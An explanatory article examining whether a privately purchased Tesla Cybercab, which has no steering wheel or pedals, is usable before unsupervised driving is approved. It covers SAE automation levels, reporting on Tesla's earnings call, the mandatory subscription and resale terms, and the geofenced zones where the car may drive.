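# Can a privately bought Tesla Cybercab be used before unsupervised driving is approved?

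## What is the Cybercab, and what does "unsupervised" mean?

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car that Tesla builds without a steering wheel, an accelerator pedal or a brake pedal. Software does all the driving. Since September 2026 Tesla has run Cybercabs alongside Model Y cars in Robotaxi, its ride-hailing service. In November it began inviting selected customers to buy one for $29,990, with deliveries possible from December (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). Unlike the owner of an ordinary Tesla, a Cybercab's owner cannot drive when the software can't manage alone, so using the car depends on whether the software is allowed to drive with nobody watching, and on who decides that.

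### The car and its history

Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026) describes a ride that starts in the Robotaxi app, where the customer enters a destination inside the service area shown on the screen. The car arrives, opens a door when it detects the customer's phone, and closes it once the passenger has buckled the seat belt. The passenger then touches "Start Ride" on a large central touchscreen, which also controls the doors, seats, temperature and music and can call Tesla's support staff. The touchscreen has no steering control, and passengers change the destination through the phone app.

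A passenger who wants to get out early can touch "Pull Over" or press a Stop button between the ceiling lights. Either one requests a stop, and the car pulls over when it can do so safely, which may take a while on a highway. In imminent danger, the passenger can pull the door lever all the way up to release the door mechanically. The car then ends the trip and brings itself to a stop in its lane, though at high speed it may pull over instead.

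Much of the Cybercab's design suits a taxi better than a family car. It has no glove box, passengers cannot open the hood, and the seats lack the standard anchors for child seats. Tesla's Robotaxi service also bars children under 13, though Tesla could drop that rule for owners. The trunk is fairly large, holding 20.2 cubic feet and up to 220 pounds.

The Cybercab weighs 3,113 pounds and has a 219-horsepower motor and a 48-kilowatt-hour battery, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab full specs revealed*, which took the figures from documents Tesla filed with the Environmental Protection Agency in May. The software uses eight exterior cameras to detect the road. The car has no lidar, the laser-based sensor that Tesla's competitor Waymo uses (Jewiss, 2026, *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*). It also has no side mirrors. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response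 Guide* (2026), written for fire and ambulance crews, says the car is "not typically" fitted with a steering wheel or pedals. *What's The Difference Between A Tesla Cybercab And A Robotaxi?* (Loynds, 2026) reports that people have seen some Cybercabs with steering wheels and drivers behind them. Those are presumably test cars.

Tesla unveiled the Cybercab prototype in October 2024. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said then that the car would probably reach production before 2027 at a price under $30,000. The first production car came off the line at Tesla's Texas factory in February 2026, and engineers tested production cars on public roads that spring. Public rides began in Austin on 3 September. The evening before, Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026).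 The service expanded to Dallas in November. Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Cybercabs ran only in those two cities at that point, while Robotaxi customers in Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami still got a Model Y.

In a video released for the Austin launch, Musk called the Cybercab "the first car that is specifically built for unsupervised full self-driving". Whether a private buyer can use the car before approval depends on what "unsupervised" means.

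### Who must act when the software fails

Engineers and regulators describe automated driving with a scale from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International is an association of engineers that writes standards for the car and aircraft industries. Its scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. The levels make more sense as descriptions of who has to respond when something goes wrong than as grades of how well the software drives.

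If a part fails or the car meets conditions its software wasn't designed for, someone or something must either keep driving or, when the trip cannot or should not continue, bring the car to a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The SAE standard calls this response "fallback" and the stopped state a "minimal risk condition".

At Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch both the road and the software all the time and step in when needed, without being prompted. If a faulty brake pulls the car to the left, the driver has to feel it and correct it. A driver who stops paying attention is still the driver and is neglecting that role, so the car remains at Level 2.

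Level 3 software does all the driving under certain conditions, including watching the road. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must be ready to take over on request. SAE gives the example of a system for freeway traffic jams that reaches a crash scene it cannot handle. The system alerts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then steers around the wreck. Some Level 3 systems can park the car themselves if the road has an empty shoulder, but being able to do this only in some circumstances does not make a system Level 4.

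At Level 4 and above, the software must be able to reach a safe stop without human help. In SAE's example, a driverless vehicle in a city center has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons assistance. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in having no limits on where and when the car can drive.

SAE International also drew up a flow chart to help designers classify driving features. A feature that needs a driver's supervision in normal operation is at most Level 2. One that relies on the driver to take over when it is not working normally is Level 3. Neither level would work for a car without controls, such as the Cybercab. A Level 2 system would depend on corrections that nobody inside could make. A Level 3 system would sooner or later ask a passenger to take over, and the passenger could press the Stop button, but the software would still have to handle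 the problem. That leaves Level 4 or 5, and Tesla describes the Cybercab as a Level 4 vehicle.

In theory, there is one way around this, because the human doesn't have to be in the car. SAE's definitions allow for a remote driver, who steers and brakes from elsewhere, and for a remote person ready to take over. A Cybercab that depended on a Tesla employee in such a role would have no driver inside, but it still would not be driving unsupervised in SAE's sense. Level 4 does allow more limited remote help. A remote helper may look through the cameras, see that the object in the lane is an empty bag, and tell the car to go on while the software keeps driving. A remote driver may also retrieve a Level 4 car that has already brought itself to a safe stop.

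Loynds, citing a report in *Wired*, writes that Tesla has admitted that humans sometimes drive its taxis remotely, but it is unclear whether they do so only to rescue stranded cars. According to Tesla's manual, emergency crews should mostly let the company remotely move a Cybercab stuck in an intersection. Gizmodo found that the manual also mentions "onboard vehicle controls" that can move the car in some situations. This provision is for clearing a road and doesn't establish that an owner could use the controls to drive home.

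SAE's standard imposes no requirements. It assigns levels by the roles a system's design gives the people and the machine, regardless of how the system performs on the road. "Level 4" on a Tesla document therefore describes the job Tesla designed the software to do. Judging how well the software does that job requires crash data.

### Driverless, but only in some places

A Level 4 car can operate without a driver, but only under the conditions its maker designed the system for, which SAE calls the "operational design domain". These may include the type of road, the weather and the time of day, and often a boundary on a map (a geofence), which can keep the car within one town. One of the SAE standard's examples of Level 4 is a ride-hailing vehicle that serves customers inside such a boundary. *Levels of Automation*, a public summary by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway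 Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), includes "within limited service areas" in its description of Level 4. The SAE chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an educational campaign, lists a "local driverless taxi" as its example of Level 4 and shows pedals and a steering wheel as optional.

Tesla limits its Robotaxis with both a design domain and a service area. The *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a Tesla document from April that covers the Model Y cars in the service, defines the design domain as all public roads, including rural ones, at any hour, even in light or moderate rain, fog and snow. It excludes flooding, heavy rain, icy roads, hurricane-strength winds and off-road driving. Under that definition, a Robotaxi could drive itself from Austin to Dallas on an ordinary day, but the app accepts only destinations inside the displayed service area,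 which the following sections call the operating area.

The boundary of the operating area is therefore an additional limit, separate from the car's design, that Tesla can change quickly. When police or firefighters report a closed road, Tesla keeps its cars at least 1,000 feet away for about an hour, or longer if the caller asks. Tesla can also expand an operating area without changing the car. The boundary is a minor inconvenience for a Robotaxi customer, who can take another taxi across it, but a Cybercab owner can't take over and drive past it because the car has no steering wheel.

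### One name for two kinds of software

Tesla already offers its customers software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised). It steers, brakes and accelerates, but the owner must watch it and be ready to take over. That makes it a Level 2 system, and Gulf News classifies it the same way. Tesla says its Robotaxi service also uses "Full Self-Driving technology", and Jewiss notes that Tesla's choice of FSD version for the Cybercab is unconfirmed. A reader could easily conclude that customers' cars and the Robotaxis in Austin run the same software.

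The taxi and the privately owned car may well share a good deal of code. Under SAE's rules, that would not put them on the same level, because one system can offer several features and the level belongs to whichever feature is switched on. The two differ in what a human is required to do. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE standard, has a good test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

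A Tesla Robotaxi can be supervised or unsupervised, and the same model of car can change from one to the other. When Tesla opened Robotaxi in Austin in June 2025, its Model Y cars carried safety drivers who could take over. Early in 2026 Tesla removed the human monitors from some of the cars, which made those cars unsupervised. *A Storm of Cybercabs* (Condon, 2026) cites figures from a monitoring site, according to which more than 200 Robotaxis in Texas and Florida were running without safety drivers by September. Tesla's Robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still have people supervising them because California's rules require it.

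Musk hopes eventually to send driverless software to hundreds of thousands of customers' Teslas as an update. People usually mean that release when they talk about unsupervised driving for owners, and it would be a larger step than adding another city to the taxi service. In April, Tesla owned and operated every vehicle in the Robotaxi fleet. If a collision or a police stop switched off a car's autonomous mode, only a Tesla representative could turn it on again, after reviewing what had happened. A privately owned Cybercab would run driverless software outside a fleet that Tesla looks after.

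### What "approved" can mean

No single US authority approves "unsupervised autonomy". People who say Tesla is waiting for approval may mean any of three separate decisions.

One question is whether the car can legally be sold. Federal law governs this, but the manufacturer itself certifies that a new car meets the safety standards, and NHTSA can challenge that certification afterwards.

Another question is whether the car may legally drive on public roads without a human driver. States decide that, and Kothari reports fewer regulatory obstacles in Texas and Florida than elsewhere.

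The last is whether Tesla has turned on the driverless software for the particular car. Only Tesla can do this, and under its sale terms a private Cybercab will not operate at all without a $299-a-month subscription.

An owner needs all three at once. Permission from Texas does nothing for a Cybercab whose software Tesla has not turned on.

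## What did Electrek argue, and does the argument hold?

On 21 October 2026, Tesla said on its third-quarter earnings call that it was trying to get Cybercabs to customers before the end of the year. That afternoon, Jameson Dow of the electric-vehicle news site Electrek replied in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that a customer would have no use for one (Dow, 2026). Tesla had not given its customers driverless software, and a Cybercab has no steering wheel for driving it manually. Most of this reasoning is sound, but Dow wrongly assumes that a Cybercab's owner must wait for the same software release as other Tesla owners.

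### What Tesla said on the call

Before each earnings call, Tesla collects questions from small shareholders through the platform Say, where they vote for questions with their shares. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reviewed the ones Tesla answered on 21 October. One was "When can we anticipate FSD unsupervised in customer cars?" Another was about owning a Cybercab. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, answered the question about customers' cars with a date of the second quarter of 2027.

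Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* quotes Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, as saying that the company was "trying to get to customers by the end of this year" with the Cybercab. Moravy said the Texas factory was already building the cars, but all of them were going into Tesla's own Robotaxi fleet. He said Tesla would start small with customers and expand as it learned, and that in time it would mainly deliver fully autonomous vehicles, starting with the Cybercab.

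Musk then lowered expectations, saying the Cybercab would primarily be "transport as a service", while the Model 3, the Model Y and the Roadster were the cars people would want to own. He added that "the vast majority of the Cybercab stuff will be essentially Tesla-owned".

"Trying" is weaker than the "will" in several headlines the next morning. Moravy also left it unclear who the customers were. Moon (2026), in *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year*, took them to be other transport companies, a fair guess because Tesla had been asking fleet operators to buy Cybercabs since September. Tesla's later sales cleared this up, and Levin, in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, describes the intended buyers as regular consumers.

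### Dow's argument, step by step

Dow wrote a short news article, not a proof, but the argument in it has a clear structure:

1. Nobody can drive a Cybercab by hand.
2. The car is therefore usable only with software that needs no human driver, which means Level 4 or Level 5.
3. Tesla expects its customers to have such software around the second quarter of 2027.
4. A Cybercab delivered in 2026 will therefore be useless to its owner until then.

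Electrek's one-line summary of the article is blunter: "you won't be able to use it at all."

Dow is right that nobody can drive the Cybercab by hand, and the missing controls make a software delay far worse for its owner than for the owner of any other Tesla. If unsupervised driving arrives a year late, a Cybercab owner can't use the car for that year, whereas a Model Y owner can keep steering or supervising FSD.

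He is also right that the Cybercab needs at least Level 4. But a Level 4 car can be limited to part of one city, so a Cybercab becomes usable as soon as its software can drive without help somewhere its owner wants to go.

That leaves the date, and the inference Dow draws from it.

### What happens in the second quarter of 2027?

Reporters who followed the same call interpreted Elluswamy's answer differently. Dow took it to give the date when customers' cars will drive unsupervised. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, calls that date an internal target for an unsupervised version of the software.

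Fourteen minutes before Dow's article appeared, Electrek published a narrower account by its editor in chief, Fred Lambert. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, Elluswamy described owners adding their cars to the Robotaxi fleet that Tesla manages. At first, the cars would drive themselves only where Robotaxi already works, so an owner could not sleep in the back of a Model Y on the way to any address they like. Mehrotra (2026), in *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet*, also gives the second quarter of 2027 as the target for the first customer-owned Model Ys to join the fleet, and adds that Tesla had yet to explain what owners would earn or how insurance would work.

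The fleet reading is probably correct, because Lambert and Mehrotra agree on what Elluswamy said would happen on that date. The shareholder had asked about unsupervised software in customers' cars, so anyone who paired the question with the date would arrive at Dow's version. Lambert's article the next day shows how the confusion could arise, because Elluswamy's answer also covered software. He said customers would get the same software that runs in the Model Y Robotaxis and the Cybercab, that it would come with FSD v15, the next major version, and that the date was "somewhere around Q2 next year".

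The November release of v15 is a further reason to treat the software version and the date separately, because v15 reached customers without unsupervised driving. Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* that the first customers began receiving it on 21 November, months ahead of the date given on the call. Tesla mainly measured the improvement by how often a human has to step in, so humans were evidently still supervising. Tesla's remaining step for 2027 is to decide to let some of those cars operate unsupervised, apparently inside its own fleet.

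The two readings overlap. If a customer's Model Y carries passengers around Austin with no one in the driver's seat, it is running unsupervised software in a customer's car, which is what the shareholder asked about. The difference matters when the owner wants to take a personal trip, especially one outside the operating area. Under the fleet reading, Tesla has given no date for such trips.

The 2027 date therefore has little bearing on Dow's argument about a Cybercab sold in 2026. It concerns when owners of existing cars might join a fleet in which Cybercabs were already running. Dow presents Moravy's forecast as part of the answer to the same question, which makes Tesla look as if it contradicted itself within a few minutes. But Lambert lists Cybercab ownership as a separate question, and Hogan also reports Moravy's forecast as a reply to a question about customer deliveries. Tesla seems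 to have given separate timetables for existing cars and Cybercabs.

The fleet reading is worse, though, for anyone who hopes to ride across the country in a private Cybercab by the summer of 2027. Dow assumed that Tesla had promised this, but under the fleet reading it had not.

### Software that exists and software an owner can use

Dow asks in his first paragraph what buyers would do with a car that has "no steering wheel and no self-driving software". Taken literally, the claim about software was false when he wrote it, because Cybercabs had been carrying paying passengers around Austin without a driver since 3 September. The whole Robotaxi fleet, including Model Ys, had driven nearly 2 million unsupervised miles by the time of the call, according to Lambert. The total in July was 380,000.

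Dow presumably meant that no such software was available to customers, which was true. His conclusion then depends on whether software that Tesla already trusts in its own fleet counts as software an owner has, and he passes over that question quickly.

There is a good case that the gap between a Tesla-owned Cybercab and a privately owned one is small. On the same street in Austin, both would meet the same traffic and have to make the same decisions. Tesla could keep the private car inside the same boundary as its taxis and withdraw permission to drive in the same storm. If the software is good enough to carry a paying passenger, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be good enough to carry the car's owner.

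But this comparison covers only the driving. Tesla's software drove those 2 million miles with the company's support. Hogan lists some of the work a driverless taxi service requires, including charging, cleaning and maintenance, and gives this as a reason Tesla's competitors use dedicated taxis. Tesla also has remote staff who monitor the cars and can take over in an emergency. The dentist would have to do some of this work or rely on Tesla to do it remotely, and the fleet's mileage is poor evidence of how well that would go.

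Tesla also has to turn the software on for each private car. On 21 October no owner had it, and Tesla had not said on what terms owners would get it. If "released" means that customers can use the software, Dow was right that Tesla had not released it.

His conclusion that a car delivered in 2026 would be useless also depends on the premise that a private Cybercab will get driverless software no earlier than a customer's Model Y. Nothing in the reported answers supports this, and there are reasons to expect the reverse. Tesla can choose who buys the first Cybercabs and where those people live. The cars are all new, and Cybercabs of the same model already run in the fleet. Customers' other cars are much more varied, and some of the older ones have a computer called Hardware 3. According to the shareholder question Tesla skipped, Tesla has acknowledged that this computer cannot support unsupervised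 driving. Turning on the software in a few Cybercabs in Austin is also a far smaller job than turning it on in customers' cars across the country.

Tesla's November sale terms followed this pattern, allowing a private Cybercab to operate only in certain zones, with a monthly subscription. The first buyers may still have to wait, since Musk said on 3 December that the software for owners was unfinished. Dow could therefore be right about the first few cars, even though the 2027 date was a weak reason for thinking so.

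### Electrek's more careful version

Electrek had made a better case against private ownership in July. In *Tesla Cybercab*, Lambert wrote that there was "no scenario" in which Tesla would sell the car to a private buyer before it could run one without a safety monitor in its own service. Tesla met that condition in September, when the Austin rides began. Lambert also wrote that the Cybercab becomes useful only once the software can run it unsupervised at scale and outside small geofenced areas. Tesla had not met this much stricter condition by the October call.

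Under the first condition, a private Cybercab could have been useful to a buyer in parts of Austin from September, but under the second it would still be useless there, even though it can complete the trip.

In August, Electrek's *Tesla’s Cybercab is about to launch* took a position between the two. Lambert wrote that the car is useful inside the areas where Tesla has validated its software, but that outside them "it's a paperweight". At the time, those areas were small zones in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando. This claim has held up better than Dow's. It is consistent with the Cybercabs already carrying passengers and with the terms on which Tesla later offered the car. It also explains why a person might reasonably refuse to buy one even though it can drive in some places.

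Even inside such a zone, the car may be of limited use. In *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, Lambert (2026) relays a passenger's complaint that a trip to the Domain, a shopping district in north Austin, took 70 minutes instead of 10 because the Cybercab could not use highways. This is one person's account, but the restriction was not limited to that ride. In October, Lambert still described the service as keeping to low-speed routes and largely staying off highways. Some of the zones are also small. Tesla's Miami map in July covered mostly West Miami and a strip toward Doral and Sweetwater. These limits matter more to someone who has spent $29,990 on the car than to a taxi passenger, who can use another service next time.

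Electrek's summer articles were too pessimistic about the size of Tesla's fleet and the sale of the Cybercab, but they were right that the car would be tied to Tesla's zones. In August, Electrek put Tesla's unsupervised fleet in Austin at roughly 17 cars, down from about 25 in the spring, and took the decline as evidence that Tesla's software was not ready to expand. By September, the count across Texas and Florida had passed 200. The July article predicted that Tesla would not sell the Cybercab to consumers in the foreseeable future, but Tesla opened orders in November.

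### Why Tesla wants to start with a few cars

Moravy said Tesla was starting small because it has things to learn, and he mentioned delivery, ownership, fleet management and having autonomous vehicles in customers' hands. Potter calls the first deliveries a pilot run, and Hogan says the customers will "more or less be beta testers".

The explanation is believable. Tesla owns its Robotaxis, so it decides what to do when one breaks down. When a customer owns the car, Tesla has to work out who notices the fault, who may work on the car and who pays. It makes sense to learn this with a handful of buyers. Supply is also limited, because Hogan puts production at a few hundred Cybercabs and Tesla wants most of them for itself.

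Musk's preference for Tesla-owned cars is harder to reconcile with Tesla's call for outside firms to buy Cybercab fleets, which Dow says it somewhat contradicts. Lambert (2026) had attacked that call in September in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, comparing the offer to the pitch that bankrupted MisterGreen, a leasing company that had bet on Teslas. His objection has some force against anyone who promises investors easy money from Cybercabs, but much less against a private sale, because a person who wants a ride to work doesn't need the car to make a profit.

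Hogan noticed a larger change in how Musk described the Cybercab. When Musk unveiled it, a big part of the pitch was that owners could send their cars out to earn fares. Two years later, he described private ownership as a sideline.

A small start also makes the deadline easy for Tesla to meet. If the company hands over five cars to chosen buyers on 30 December, it fulfils Moravy's aim. But whether Dow was right would depend on whether those buyers could then go anywhere in the cars.

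### The missed dates

Electrek's writers reasonably distrust Tesla's schedule. Dow writes that for a decade, the company's standard answer about when unsupervised driving would arrive had been the end of the next year. Lambert writes that since 2016, Musk has been selling customers the idea of sleeping while the car drives.

Tesla made a forecast specific enough to check on its October 2025 earnings call. It expected Robotaxi to reach eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of that year, and expected to remove the safety drivers in much of Austin by then, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). It began removing the drivers early in 2026, slightly late. The expansion took longer. By July 2026 the service had spread from Austin to only a handful of other cities, all in Texas and Florida, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*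 (2026). In October, almost ten months after the deadline, Lambert counted six metropolitan areas.

The promise has also failed owners of Hardware 3 cars, who paid for unsupervised driving that their cars' computers cannot run. One of their questions for the October call was when they would learn whether they could have a free upgrade. It ranked fifth by shareholder support, but Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked ones.

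Tesla has badly missed its forecasts of how soon, and how widely, cars will drive with nobody watching, but it has done better with the car itself. Musk's 2024 forecasts of the car's production date and price came true. The Austin launch happened on 3 September, against an internal target of the end of August. Even v15, which in July Tesla was aiming to release in late 2026 or early 2027, began reaching customers in November.

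The second-quarter 2027 target belongs to this last group, so a buyer should treat it as the earliest plausible date and not plan around it. In July, Electrek reported Musk's explanation that Robotaxi had grown slowly because Tesla had to validate safety before expanding. Such work can easily overrun. If it does, customers' Model Ys will join the fleet later, and a Cybercab will probably stay inside its zones for longer.

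Tesla's record of delays is weaker evidence about a Cybercab sold to someone in Austin this winter, because software already drives Cybercabs through that city. Tesla still has to finish what an owner needs, deliver the car and turn the software on. It could be late with any of these, but they are much smaller tasks than achieving unsupervised driving, which it has been postponing since 2016.

Dow's word "useless" is therefore too broad. The same Cybercab could take one buyer to work in Austin but be unable to leave another buyer's driveway in Denver, and Tesla could change either situation by changing where the car is allowed to drive or by turning off a subscription. A prospective owner would learn more by asking where the car can be used, who can use it, and who sets the terms.

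## What is Tesla selling, and where can an owner ride?

On 13 November 2026, Tesla's Robotaxi account on X began inviting "select customers" to buy a Cybercab for personal use for $29,990 before tax. That is less than the price of the most basic Model 3 (Anderson, 2026, *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To Private Buyers, With Prices Starting At $29,990*). The car will drive only in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida, and only while its owner pays Tesla $299 a month.

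### The offer

Tesla posted screenshots of the order page and the invitation email. A buyer pays a non-refundable $1,000 deposit to hold a delivery window in December, and Tesla plans to make the first deliveries in Austin. Tesla does not guarantee the date, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers*. It also has not explained how it chooses whom to invite or how many cars it will sell this way.

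The second line of the order is the Autonomy Subscription, with its box already checked and the first month included. Ehsan (2026), in *Tesla Just Started Taking Orders for a Car With No Steering Wheel*, quotes the fine print: "Subscription and regular vehicle maintenance required to operate." The wording suggests that neglecting maintenance could also leave an owner with a car that won't move, though most coverage has focused on the subscription.

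Besides the driving, the fee covers connectivity, remote support, roadside assistance, towing up to about 50 miles, tires, windshields, cabin filters and camera cleaning, according to Ehsan, who worked from screenshots of the subscription agreement. The owner still pays for insurance, registration, charging, parking and ordinary cleaning.

A Model Y needs a tow truck when it breaks down, but a Cybercab also needs one to go anywhere its software won't drive it. Someone moving from Austin to Houston, roughly 160 miles away, would have to put the car on a truck and would probably have to pay for the transport.

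The subscription renews monthly, and the owner can cancel at any time. Customers who cancel FSD (Supervised), which costs $99 a month on Tesla's other cars, can still drive by hand, but a Cybercab owner who cancels can't use the car. Tesla gives 30 days' notice before raising the price and treats continued use of the service after a rule change as agreement to the change. It doesn't refund any part of the month if the owner cancels or Tesla cuts off access. These terms would be ordinary for a streaming service, but they are harder on someone who has already spent $29,990 and can refuse a higher price only by no longer using the car.

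The day after orders opened, Musk wrote on X that the fee should come down to match what other Tesla owners pay for FSD and connectivity, about $115 a month (Malik, 2026, *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet*). He gave no date for a cut, and a buyer who signs now agrees to $299.

### How many cars, and when?

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month, with broader sales sometime in 2027. Levin notes that this would be the first sale to the public of a self-driving vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Musk said software an owner needs was still a week or two away. If Tesla waits for it, the first buyers will get their cars around the middle of December at the earliest.

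Tesla had delivered no Cybercabs to private buyers by 23 November, according to Renesis (2026, *Marques Brownlee shares an update on his Tesla Cybercab order*). No report of a completed private delivery had appeared by 5 December.

Tesla does not seem to be short of Cybercabs. Malik reports that during a recent factory tour by Munro Live, Tesla said it was building them faster than it was adding them to the Robotaxi service, so the production line did not run every day. The small number of private sales is therefore more likely due to the unfinished software, or to caution about handing such a car to an owner, than to production problems.

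The best-known buyer is Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer on YouTube, who received an invitation in November and ordered a car. He wrote that it would be "a paperweight" if he took it home to New Jersey, where it could not drive him anywhere.

TechSpot took the invitation email to mean that buyers must live in a city with a Robotaxi service, but Tesla invited Brownlee anyway and confirmed his order. Malik reports, however, that Tesla could deliver only to Austin, Houston, Dallas, Fort Worth and San Antonio. The deposit is not refundable, so buyers should check for themselves whether the car will work where they live.

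### What the contract allows

The fullest account of the purchase contract comes from Muller (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab*, who obtained the initial agreements for the news site Axios.

An owner may not sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission. The penalty is at least $50,000, about two-thirds more than the car costs, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. Muller mentions no end date for the restriction.

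Tesla has used such clauses before to stop early buyers from reselling a scarce car at a profit. Electrek's *Tesla makes Signature Edition buyers sign no-resale agreement with $50,000 penalty* describes one for a limited edition of the Model S and Model X. A buyer who resells one of those cars within the first year owes $50,000 or the full resale value, whichever is greater. Tesla threatened a similar penalty in the Cybertruck contract for owners who resold without first offering the truck back to the company. Tesla later dropped that clause, and CarScoops reported that the company did not appear to have fined anyone.

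Tesla may never collect the penalty on a Cybercab either, but it can make an unauthorized sale pointless without going to court, because the buyer of a used Cybercab needs Tesla to turn on the software. Someone who bought a Cybertruck against Tesla's wishes could still drive it home. The restriction is most awkward for an owner who takes a job in another state or whose street Tesla drops from the operating area. The obvious solution would be to sell the car, but the owner would need Tesla's permission.

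Owners also generally can't let someone else use the car without riding along, although Tesla can authorize exceptions through its app. The car has two seats, so an owner can take only one other person. Muller asks whether an owner could send the car to fetch a spouse or a teenager. Under the first agreements, that seems to require Tesla's approval.

For now, owners cannot use the car for paid work to offset the monthly fee. The terms prohibit ride-hailing and delivery jobs without Tesla's authorization, and TechSpot reports that owners cannot put the car on Tesla's own network either.

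Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that Tesla can also suspend the autonomous driving features if an owner violates the subscription agreement. A Cybercab cannot be used on public roads without those features.

Tesla has good reasons to have some of this control. If engineers discover a dangerous fault in the software, everyone on the road is better off if Tesla can stop the cars that night. Tesla also needs to know who has a driverless car and how to reach them. But neither reason justifies disabling a safe car because its owner sold it without Tesla's permission. A contract could allow Tesla to stop cars immediately for safety, but require notice and a chance to appeal in a commercial dispute. The published accounts of Tesla's agreements don't describe any such distinction.

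They also leave open what Tesla would owe an owner whose car it wrongly switched off. Tesla's existing terms for FSD (Supervised) limit reimbursement in a dispute to one monthly payment. If the Cybercab agreement has the same limit, an owner who loses the use of a $29,990 car would get back at most $299, so a buyer should look for that clause before signing.

### Eight cities, or parts of them

Tesla lists eight supported cities: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Renesis puts the number at five, probably because Tesla was accepting orders for delivery only in the five Texas cities. Tesla plans to make the first deliveries only in Austin.

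It is less certain than most coverage suggests that a private Cybercab will be allowed everywhere a Robotaxi goes. Anderson writes that the supported areas are those where the Robotaxi service operates, and Ehsan and Malik also describe the limit as the Robotaxi geofences. They are probably right, since Tesla has little reason to set separate boundaries for a few owners. But Tesla refers only to "supported service areas", which does not commit it to giving owners the same boundaries as its taxis.

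Tesla's own Cybercabs ran only in Austin and Dallas in November, so an owner who took one to Houston would be using it where Tesla had not yet run its own. Tesla might well allow this, because the two models share much of their technology. Or it might not allow private Cybercabs in a city until its own have driven there for a while, which would be sensible and would shorten the list of eight.

A city's name is a poor guide to the size of its Robotaxi zone. Potter writes that the operating areas may be smaller than Tesla's marketing maps suggest. Teslarati put the Austin service area at about 190 square miles after its third expansion in 2025. The City of Austin covers roughly 320 square miles and its metropolitan area more than 4,000, so the zone was equal to about three-fifths of the city's area and less than a twentieth of the region's. Tesla has changed its maps since then.

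Such a zone is more useful than its area suggests, because homes, offices and restaurants are concentrated near the center, but it is less useful to anyone who lives in a suburb. Miami is the oddest case. Its July zone lay mostly in and around West Miami, a separate municipality outside the City of Miami, so someone with a Miami address could have lived in a "supported city" and been unable to use the car at all.

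Tesla may expand, shrink or shift these boundaries. Ehsan reports a promise of a month's notice before a price change, but mentions no such promise for zone changes. Growth is more likely, given how much Tesla has staked on expanding Robotaxi, and Musk says the Cybercab will be available nationwide as regulators approve it. But if the boundary moves inward by half a mile, an owner near the edge may no longer be able to ride from home.

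### A week with a Cybercab

A trip is possible only if its start, destination and entire route are inside the operating area. Suppose an owner lives in central Austin, with home and office well inside the boundary, and wants to make these trips in one week (the locations are invented).

| Trip | Start | Destination | Route | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: to the office and back | Inside | Inside | Inside | Yes |
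| Tuesday: dinner with parents in a suburb | Inside | Outside | Leaves the zone | No |
| Wednesday: to a friend across town, by a road that briefly leaves the zone | Inside | Inside | Leaves the zone | Only if the car can find another way |
| Thursday: sending the empty car to fetch a partner | Inside | Inside | Inside | Only with Tesla's permission |
| Saturday: to San Antonio | Inside | Inside another zone | Leaves the zone | No |
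| Sunday: home from a repair shop beyond the boundary | Outside | Inside | Starts outside | No, the car needs a tow |

Monday's commute is the trip most buyers will have in mind and the one they would make most often, so the car would be more useful in a week like this than the column of answers makes it look. It would complete the commute ten times before failing once, on the trip to San Antonio.

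Austin and San Antonio are both on Tesla's list, but the car can't travel between them unless Tesla joins the two zones along some 80 miles of road. On Wednesday the software might find a way around, but a detour can be long, as it was for the Austin passenger whose ride took 70 minutes.

Even a high share of reachable places leaves a surprising number of broken days. Suppose that 90% of the places an owner visits are inside the zone, and that each stop is independent of the others. The chance that all five stops on a busy day are inside is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times:

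0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The car could handle the whole day about 59% of the time. If 80% of places were inside, that would fall to 33%. For the car to handle nine such days out of ten, almost 98% of places would have to be inside.

Real errands are not independent, which usually helps. People go to the same office every day and shop near home, so someone who lives, works and shops in central Austin would do much better than 59%. The calculation is most useful as a warning to people who see on the map that nearly everywhere they go is covered and conclude that they can get rid of their other car.

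Most of an owner's days begin and end at home. If the home is outside the zone, the car cannot leave home, even if every other place the owner visits is inside the zone. The owner could rent a parking space inside the zone, but would then need another way to reach the Cybercab each morning.

### The cost over ten years

The purchase price includes the first month's subscription, so someone who keeps the car for ten years makes 119 further payments:

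$29,990 + (119 × $299) = $65,571

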